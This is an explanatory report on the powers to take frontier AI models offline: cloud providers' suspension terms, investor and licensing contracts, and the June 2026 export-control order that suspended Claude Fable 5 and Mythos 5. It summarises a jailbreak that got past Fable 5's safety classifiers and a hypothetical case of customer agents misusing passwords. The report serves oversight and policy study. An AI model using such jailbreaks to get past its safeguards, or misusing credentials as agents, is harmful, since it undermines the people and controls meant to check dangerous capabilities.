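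On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, concerning the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions belonging to a unit within the ministry, including some storage and AI services. The ministry remained a customer, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

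A cloud company can therefore remove one part of a large customer's service and leave the rest running. But this can be slow when the provider knows little about the customer's activities. Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's own business records and had not looked at the ministry's content. Microsoft suspended the services seven weeks after the newspaper report. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the original story, so the suspension may have come too late to affect the recordings.

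### Hosting a developer and reselling its model

A cloud company can have two relationships with an AI developer, and may have both at once. It can resell the developer's model to its own customers, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock. It can also host the developer, renting out the computers the developer uses to train models and run its own API.

A cloud company can fairly easily stop reselling a developer's model, because it operates the service and can remove one model from its catalogue while the others keep working. It can also act against a single customer whose agents are causing trouble, and it has a reasonable chance of noticing the trouble because it checks for abuse. Google Cloud, for example, uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts to see whether a violation has occurred, under a clause dated October 2024 (Google Cloud,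 2026).

A cloud provider's contracts with its customers are a minor obstacle to cutting off a developer. AWS and Google both promise 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function, but AWS makes an exception for emergencies and Google for serious security risks. Microsoft sells other publishers' products, including some models, on terms those publishers set, so a customer may have to deal with both companies to learn why a model has disappeared.

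Removing a model from one catalogue leaves it running everywhere else, including on the developer's own API. To stop that API, the cloud company would have to act as the developer's host, which is much harder. The developer's account may contain its public service, training runs, internal tools and customer records alongside the model. A cloud company can suspend part of an account, but it first has to know which machines are running the model. AWS promises not to look at customers' content except to provide its services or comply with the law. Without the developer's help, it might have to choose between suspending far too much and missing machines that are running the model.

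Removing a model from a catalogue also does the provider less commercial harm than shutting down a developer's main computing. The provider loses some sales, and its customers can often switch to a competing model. Shutting down the developer's main computing could interrupt thousands of businesses. The standard terms exclude most damages for lost business, but the provider could still lose the future spending of one of its largest customers. A developer with several hosts might also keep operating. Anthropic, for example, has computing agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

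In the Friday-evening example, all three clouds could probably act within minutes of deciding to suspend the customer whose agents are misusing passwords. They could withdraw the model from their catalogues almost as easily. If Google used its slower procedure instead, the customer would have until 6 p.m. on Saturday to correct the violation. AWS allows two business days for prohibited content, which would run until Tuesday. The developer's own API would stay up unless its host was willing to cut off a major customer over evidence that experts dispute.

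### What private contracts may change

All of this assumes that the standard terms apply. Google's do not apply to a customer that has signed an offline version of the agreement, and AWS also recognises other agreements governing a customer's use of its services. Large developers spend billions of dollars on computing, so they have a strong reason to negotiate their own terms, particularly where the cloud company is also an investor.

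A developer might obtain special terms like those given to other customers. AWS's terms for US federal agencies (AWS, 2020) allowed it to suspend an account immediately, but required it to notify the agency's contracting officer in writing. AWS also promised to work with that officer to resolve the problem and to restore access promptly afterwards. A frontier developer could ask for the same protections, or for a longer period to fix a problem and a guarantee that the provider will suspend only the affected servers.

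The public does not know which of these protections the largest developers have. Their contracts might make an emergency suspension nearly impossible or give the provider more power than the standard terms do. An official who plans to rely on a cloud company's contractual rights should ask to see the contract before an emergency.

### Cloud companies as enforcers for the government

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed giving cloud companies a formal role in regulation. They argued that these companies could secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules against customers who broke them. The paper suggested that a provider could often tell a large training run from ordinary use of a model, and estimate how much computing each used, without reading the customer's data. If so, a provider would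 have a better chance of finding the right machines to stop.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would also have required identity checks and let the department restrict some foreign accounts. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Even if finished, the rule would have done little about an American developer, because it targeted foreign customers.

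Congress used the threat of penalties to make hosting companies help enforce the TikTok law. California's plan for AI gives cloud providers a smaller role than Heim and colleagues proposed.

These proposals are attractive mainly because a few cloud companies serve a large share of the market and already know who their customers are. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI models. If they could decide for themselves when to suspend a developer, they could abuse that power against competitors, and their investments in developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI could make them too lenient towards those companies. Having an independent official make the decision and the cloud company carry it out would reduce both problems. Even then, no outside cloud company could cut off developers that run models in their own data centres, as Google, Meta and xAI do.

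## Do investors and compute partners have a say?

Nothing in the published terms lets an investor order a frontier model offline. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested tens of billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have more influence as suppliers of computing power than as investors. Withholding computing power would usually slow a developer without stopping its models. Microsoft has its own licence to OpenAI's models, so it may be able to keep a model running even after OpenAI wants it stopped.

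Few outsiders have seen the contracts. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic and described them in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff blacked out commercial secrets and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term without naming it. The documents also stop in September 2024, before the companies rewrote several agreements. For later terms, the public must rely on company announcements, share-offering documents and press reports.

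### What Microsoft gets from OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. According to Microsoft (2025), Microsoft held about 27% of the for-profit company after the restructuring, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032.

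Some of Microsoft's rights depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can match people at most mental work. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, a panel of independent experts would check the claim. If the panel confirmed it, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. No published term let the panel stop a model.

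The companies revised the deal in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud. OpenAI would keep paying a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and the payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took those words to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the process for judging AGI was unchanged. Microsoft did not mention the panel in April, so the panel may still have a role in deciding when the research rights expire.

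### What Amazon and Google get from Anthropic

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply its computers, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the two companies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. At the end of 2025, the cloud companies were also responsible for collecting 60% of the money customers owed Anthropic.

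Anthropic has promised large payments in return. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the draft that lists $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a commitment to spend up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business makes the competing Grok models, under agreements that run into 2029.

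Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". The warning is not evidence that any supplier has threatened to cut Anthropic off, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Votes and board seats

Shareholders do not decide which products a company runs. At most they elect directors, who can replace the managers, and that takes far longer than a weekend. Amazon and Google cannot elect directors at Anthropic because, according to thezvi, they receive Class N shares, which carry no vote unless sold to someone else. The founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Anthropic's trust elects most of the board. Public shareholders will therefore be in the minority for as long as the founders' share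 exists.

Microsoft is a much larger shareholder in OpenAI, but the nonprofit can remove the company's directors. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. FTC staff note that one person had previously sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Microsoft did not describe its voting rights when it announced its new stake in 2025.

A large investor can still apply pressure without a vote. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, which made it much harder for the board to refuse to reinstate him. An investor could use the same kind of pressure to get a dangerous model withdrawn, but its financial interest will usually favour keeping the model on sale.

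### Consultation, consent and equal treatment

Investors sometimes negotiate a right to be consulted about certain decisions or to veto them. The FTC staff found at least one partnership that let the cloud company's leaders advise the developer, and at least one that required advance notice of important decisions. The staff's public account of these rights includes no veto over releasing or running a model, though the redacted text could contain one. Even a veto would work poorly as an emergency stop, because it lets an investor block a new decision but not force managers to end something they are already doing.

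Promises to treat clouds equally might matter more. At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from launching a model on its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud, so a partner that was slow to prepare could delay a release. Microsoft has less room to delay releases under its current agreement. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, but OpenAI can go elsewhere if Microsoft cannot support what the products need and chooses not to.

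Equal treatment could also complicate a partial withdrawal. In the Friday-evening example, the developer might want to remove its model only from the cloud where it can see least of what customers' agents are doing. If it had promised that cloud the same models as its own API, the cloud company could call the removal a breach. Withdrawing the model everywhere would avoid that complaint but cut off many more customers. A careful developer would have negotiated a safety exception, but the public cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic did.

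### Must a licensed partner obey a withdrawal?

If the developer's managers decide to withdraw the model everywhere, they can switch off their own API at once. Whether cloud providers must also withdraw it depends on the permission each provider has to offer the model.

A cloud company that only resells the model would normally lose the right to do so once the developer validly ended the arrangement, perhaps after a notice period. A partner with its own licence and copy of the weights is in a much stronger position. A developer that has sold a fixed-term licence usually cannot cancel it early unless the contract says so. The developer's decision to stop its own sales of the model would not by itself end anyone else's licence.

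Microsoft appears to have a licence of this stronger kind. Its 2025 summary lists model weights, inference code and the code for fine-tuning, or adapting, a model among the things it kept rights to. With those and its own data centres, Microsoft would have most of what it needs to run a model without OpenAI's help. FTC staff quote its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying during the crisis over Altman's dismissal that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". But his remark is weak evidence of what Microsoft could do if OpenAI were still in business and wanted a model stopped for safety reasons.

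The companies' announcements do not mention withdrawing a model. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", and OpenAI could argue that running a model it considers unsafe would breach that condition. Microsoft could reply that the condition applies only to those later models, and that it had paid for access through 2032 and built products on it. Microsoft did not explain in 2025 what the guardrails were or who would judge them, and it left the phrase out of its April 2026 announcement. The full contract may well require Microsoft to suspend a model at OpenAI's request, in which case OpenAI would easily win the dispute.

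OpenAI might instead try to reclassify the model as research, because Microsoft's rights to research expired sooner under the 2025 terms. Those terms defined research to include models "intended for internal deployment or research only". If OpenAI withdrew a model from sale and kept using it internally, it could argue that the model now met that definition. Microsoft would say that OpenAI had intended the model for customers. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release and then held back, would be harder to classify. Even if OpenAI's argument succeeded, it would not help much in an emergency, because Microsoft would keep its research rights until they expired.

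Microsoft would have good reason to comply even if it did not have to. After OpenAI publicly called a model dangerous, anyone the model then harmed would have a stronger case against Microsoft for keeping it running. Microsoft would be most tempted to refuse if its own engineers thought the alarm was false and its customers depended on the model, which is roughly the situation in the Friday-evening example.

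It is unclear whether Amazon or Google has similar rights to Claude. The FTC staff studied three partnerships and found that more than one gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models and source code, in some cases with rights to test or commercialise it. Only one of the three involved OpenAI and the other two involved Anthropic, so at least one of Anthropic's partners must have had such access in 2024. The staff did not publish which one, or whether it could run Claude without Anthropic's continuing consent.

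An official who wants an OpenAI model offline should therefore address the order to Microsoft as well, if the law allows it.

### Missed payments

Suppliers have grounds to cut off a developer that stops paying its bills, as the standard cloud terms show. This could stop a model if enough suppliers acted together, but they cannot choose when a developer stops paying, and nonpayment has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

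A default also looks unlikely for now. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's account. One cloud company called default "improbable" in an internal document quoted by the FTC staff. It expected that if a developer defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. That would make it easier for the company to drop a developer that could not pay, at least while demand for AI chips stayed high.

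A long shutdown could make default more likely. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. Slower growth could therefore increase the risk of default under its financing agreements, and switching off a popular model would increase that risk much faster. Anthropic could easily afford a weekend offline but might not be able to afford several months, which gives managers who know this another reason to keep a model running.

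Some creditors are only indirectly connected to the model. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would presumably want the chips back or a new tenant for them. Taking the chips would reduce Anthropic's capacity, but Claude could continue running on other machines.

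Bankruptcy might not end a partner's licence either. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally lets a company keep using intellectual property it has licensed, even if the bankrupt owner abandons the contract. If OpenAI went bankrupt and its own service closed, Microsoft might still be able to offer the same models.

### Refusing more capacity

Microsoft could once have stopped almost everything OpenAI did by refusing to host it. Under the terms the companies reaffirmed in 2023, Azure ran all of OpenAI's research, products and API. OpenAI has since found other suppliers and investors. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with AWS but took no legal action.

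If a supplier refuses only to provide additional capacity, the existing machines keep running, but the developer might have to postpone its next training run or ration access to its current models. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing, so refusing or delaying delivery could also delay the loan.

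Taking back existing capacity would do more damage, but the known terms require months of notice. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that either side could end its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by a 90-day cancellation right. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* notes that SpaceX's filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. The companies have since enlarged the deal, and the notice period may have changed.

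Musk also wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause, but it was not in the companies' press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm to humanity, and called the condition a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Even if the clause exists, AWS's ordinary power to suspend a customer over a security risk would probably be easier to use, because AWS would have much less to prove. If SpaceX did reclaim its computers, Claude would probably become slower or less available but stay online, because Anthropic has other hosts.

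In an emergency, a partner's knowledge of the developer may be more useful than its control over chips. The FTC staff found that cloud companies received confidential performance data on their partners' models, and that at least one partnership let the companies place engineers on each other's teams. A partner could therefore be among the first to learn that a model is dangerous. If it cannot persuade the developer to act, it can go to the government, as Amazon did with its report on Anthropic's Fable 5.

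## How did the US government take two Claude models offline in June 2026?

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within about five hours it shut out everyone. Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier, stayed offline for almost three weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the department had the authority, and no court has decided the question.

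### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Claude to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

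Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. Accounts differ about how the findings reached the government. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. The Irish Times reports that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

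Those officials already distrusted Anthropic. The company had fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have settled an argument already under way.

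Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Amodei replied that the flaw was narrow. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.

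On Axios's timeline, the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., before the letter arrived in the early evening, although some reports treat them as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The phone call was therefore a demand, and nothing on the public record suggests that Anthropic had a legal duty to obey it. The letter did create a legal duty, effective immediately, and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

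### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this by publishing rules, but it can act much faster by sending a company an is-informed letter. In the letter, BIS privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the company must comply from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

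The Anthropic letter was far broader. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it required a licence to send either model to any destination in the world, or to provide it to any foreign person anywhere. The second requirement relies on the concept of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but the letter would cover, for example, a Canadian engineer working in Anthropic's San Francisco office on a work visa.

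Anthropic already blocked users in countries the US government considers adversaries, but this was not enough because location does not reveal nationality. The company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including those who reached them through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Its older Claude models stayed online.

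Lutnick's letter, as quoted in the press, imposed a licence rule rather than ordering a shutdown. Officials had asked for a shutdown earlier in the day, and the rule led to one because Anthropic could not apply it user by user. This might not work against every developer. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans in the United States, and its American staff could have kept using the model internally. The letter also went only to Anthropic. If a partner holds its own copy of a model's weights, as Microsoft appears to hold OpenAI's, BIS might have to send that partner a separate letter.

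### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick wrote that he was acting because of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what created the risk, and Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

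David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, was more specific in public, saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He added that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested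 could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but at least one outside expert who had seen Amazon's report agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions people normally ask when defending a system. She considered the government's response far out of proportion to the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

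Anthropic's tests are good evidence of what the Amazon researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further. This matters because Fable 5 has greater underlying hacking ability than the models Anthropic compared it with. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the government worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5 and left GPT-5.5 alone. Anthropic replied that the technique got past only the outermost part of its safeguards, where it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

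The government has published nothing that would let outsiders test its view. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description, although CAISI may have known less on 12 June than it did two weeks later.

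### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by the next day. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, two weeks after the order. In a letter quoted by Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, nor did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated the risk of the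 models being diverted. Fable 5 still required a licence. According to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Lutnick kept the right to change the requirements again if circumstances changed.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, while customers of the three big cloud providers waited a little longer. The licence requirement for Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but the model was unavailable on Anthropic's services for 19, which is why published accounts give different lengths for the shutdown.

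Anthropic had to change its product and how it worked with the government. It worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, and to set aside computing power for government research.

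Anthropic was already doing some of this work with federal agencies, so the order did not cause all of it. But the company negotiated the final terms while its best product was offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave officials considerable leverage. Because the talks were private, other developers cannot tell what they would have to do to get their own models restored.

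### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which fit the order to different degrees.

One possible legal basis is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that concern. However, the law firm found no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person in the world. A risk that Russian military intelligence might use Fable 5 doesn't obviously justify cutting off a civilian in Canada. The government's best reply is probably that a foreign agent can pose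 as anyone, so only a general rule would work.

The other is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on finding a military-intelligence user. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

Its weakness is procedural. Six days after the shutdown, four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before the government identifies a technology as "emerging" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The signatories included two Republicans and Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. Section 4817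 does mention individual notices to companies as a form of interim control, which helps Commerce. But it allows those controls on technologies already identified through the section's own process, and Commerce has not shown that it put Claude through that process.

Kessler told the House committee in July that no review by other agencies was needed. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments take part in decisions on licence applications, but that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process. This describes how BIS handles such letters in general, but does not explain how the department met the requirements of section 4817.

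### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions control exports, so they apply only if letting someone use Claude counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, the answers it produces, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case, because giving them to a foreigner looks much like transferring any other sensitive technology. But API users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem. BIS also had no rule in force listing model weights as a controlled item. The Biden administration had written one in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

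Access is much harder to treat as an export, largely because of BIS's own statements. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

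Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology. They ask why Congress would need to grant a power that BIS already had. This point is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power.

Commerce has not published a defence. Harvard Law Review expects the department to rely on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. If a competitor can copy much of what Claude can do by using it enough, giving access to Claude might amount to slowly releasing the technology. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny because it has repeatedly complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were distilling Claude.

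The deemed-export rule's treatment of ordinary software weakens the government's case. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run and people generally cannot read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but it takes a lot of effort. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of such laborious reverse engineering does not turn object code into a release, the possibility of distillation should not do so for Claude's answers. Commerce could argue for different treatment if distillation is easier, cheaper or more damaging than reverse engineering. But the danger comes from a few customers sending enormous numbers of questions, which would justify limits on those customers more readily than a ban on every foreigner.

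Rozenshtein's theory about answers avoids much of this difficulty. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, which can be software for carrying out cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user detailed instructions for building an attack tool, the answer itself might be controlled technology. Whether Anthropic had released it would not be in dispute, because the user would be reading it.

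That theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. He named the two models but, as Mayer Brown notes, did not identify the controlled items that their answers would help someone develop. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein himself thought the government could defend a complete ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

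Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote on 15 June, before the text was public, and had to guess which powers Lutnick had used. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Harvard Law Review, which had access to the text, judged the order's legal backing novel and uncertain. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for the ordinary users whose loss of access turned the order into a shutdown.

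### Could anyone challenge the order in court?

Anthropic objected in public but complied, and tried to negotiate an end to the order. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada. That probably strengthened Legion's case, because Lutnick's letter covered the Canadians directly. The government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic chose to suspend access for everyone.

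Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on presidential emergency powers. It also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law protects from such controls.

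Export law makes a case like this difficult. People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an arbitrary decision. But 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts decisions made under the export-control statute from the act's judicial review provisions. A company therefore cannot sue under the act to argue that Commerce weighed the evidence badly, which was Anthropic's main complaint.

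A company can still argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or had no authority to act at all. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington heard a claim that Commerce had broken the plain terms of an earlier export law, even though that law also restricted judicial review. Legion's central argument was similar, because if using Claude is not an export, Commerce had no power over it. The Cato Institute therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says a developer has "no recourse for appeal" against such an order. But it is right that a company will struggle to challenge a decision when the government has not published its reasons.

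The court never ruled on these questions because Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The order had lasted less than three weeks, and Legion sued on the eleventh day. A future order could end just as quickly, leaving the next company with the same legal uncertainty and reasons to negotiate.

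Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon is a poor guide to how a judge would have ruled on the Commerce order. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found the Pentagon's supply chain risk label to be unlawful retaliation. In September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, a divided appeals court in Washington held that national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Those cases involved the government's choice of its own suppliers, while the Commerce order affected what Anthropic could sell to everyone else. A court might therefore have demanded a clearer legal basis for the order, but it might also have deferred to the government on the danger.

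### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much softer approach. It directed agencies to set up, by 1 August, a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers could then choose trusted partners for early access. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the system covered. The order did not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

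Anthropic had already done much of what this system would require. It had helped the government test Fable 5, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. If so, cooperating beforehand gave Anthropic little protection once officials changed their minds.

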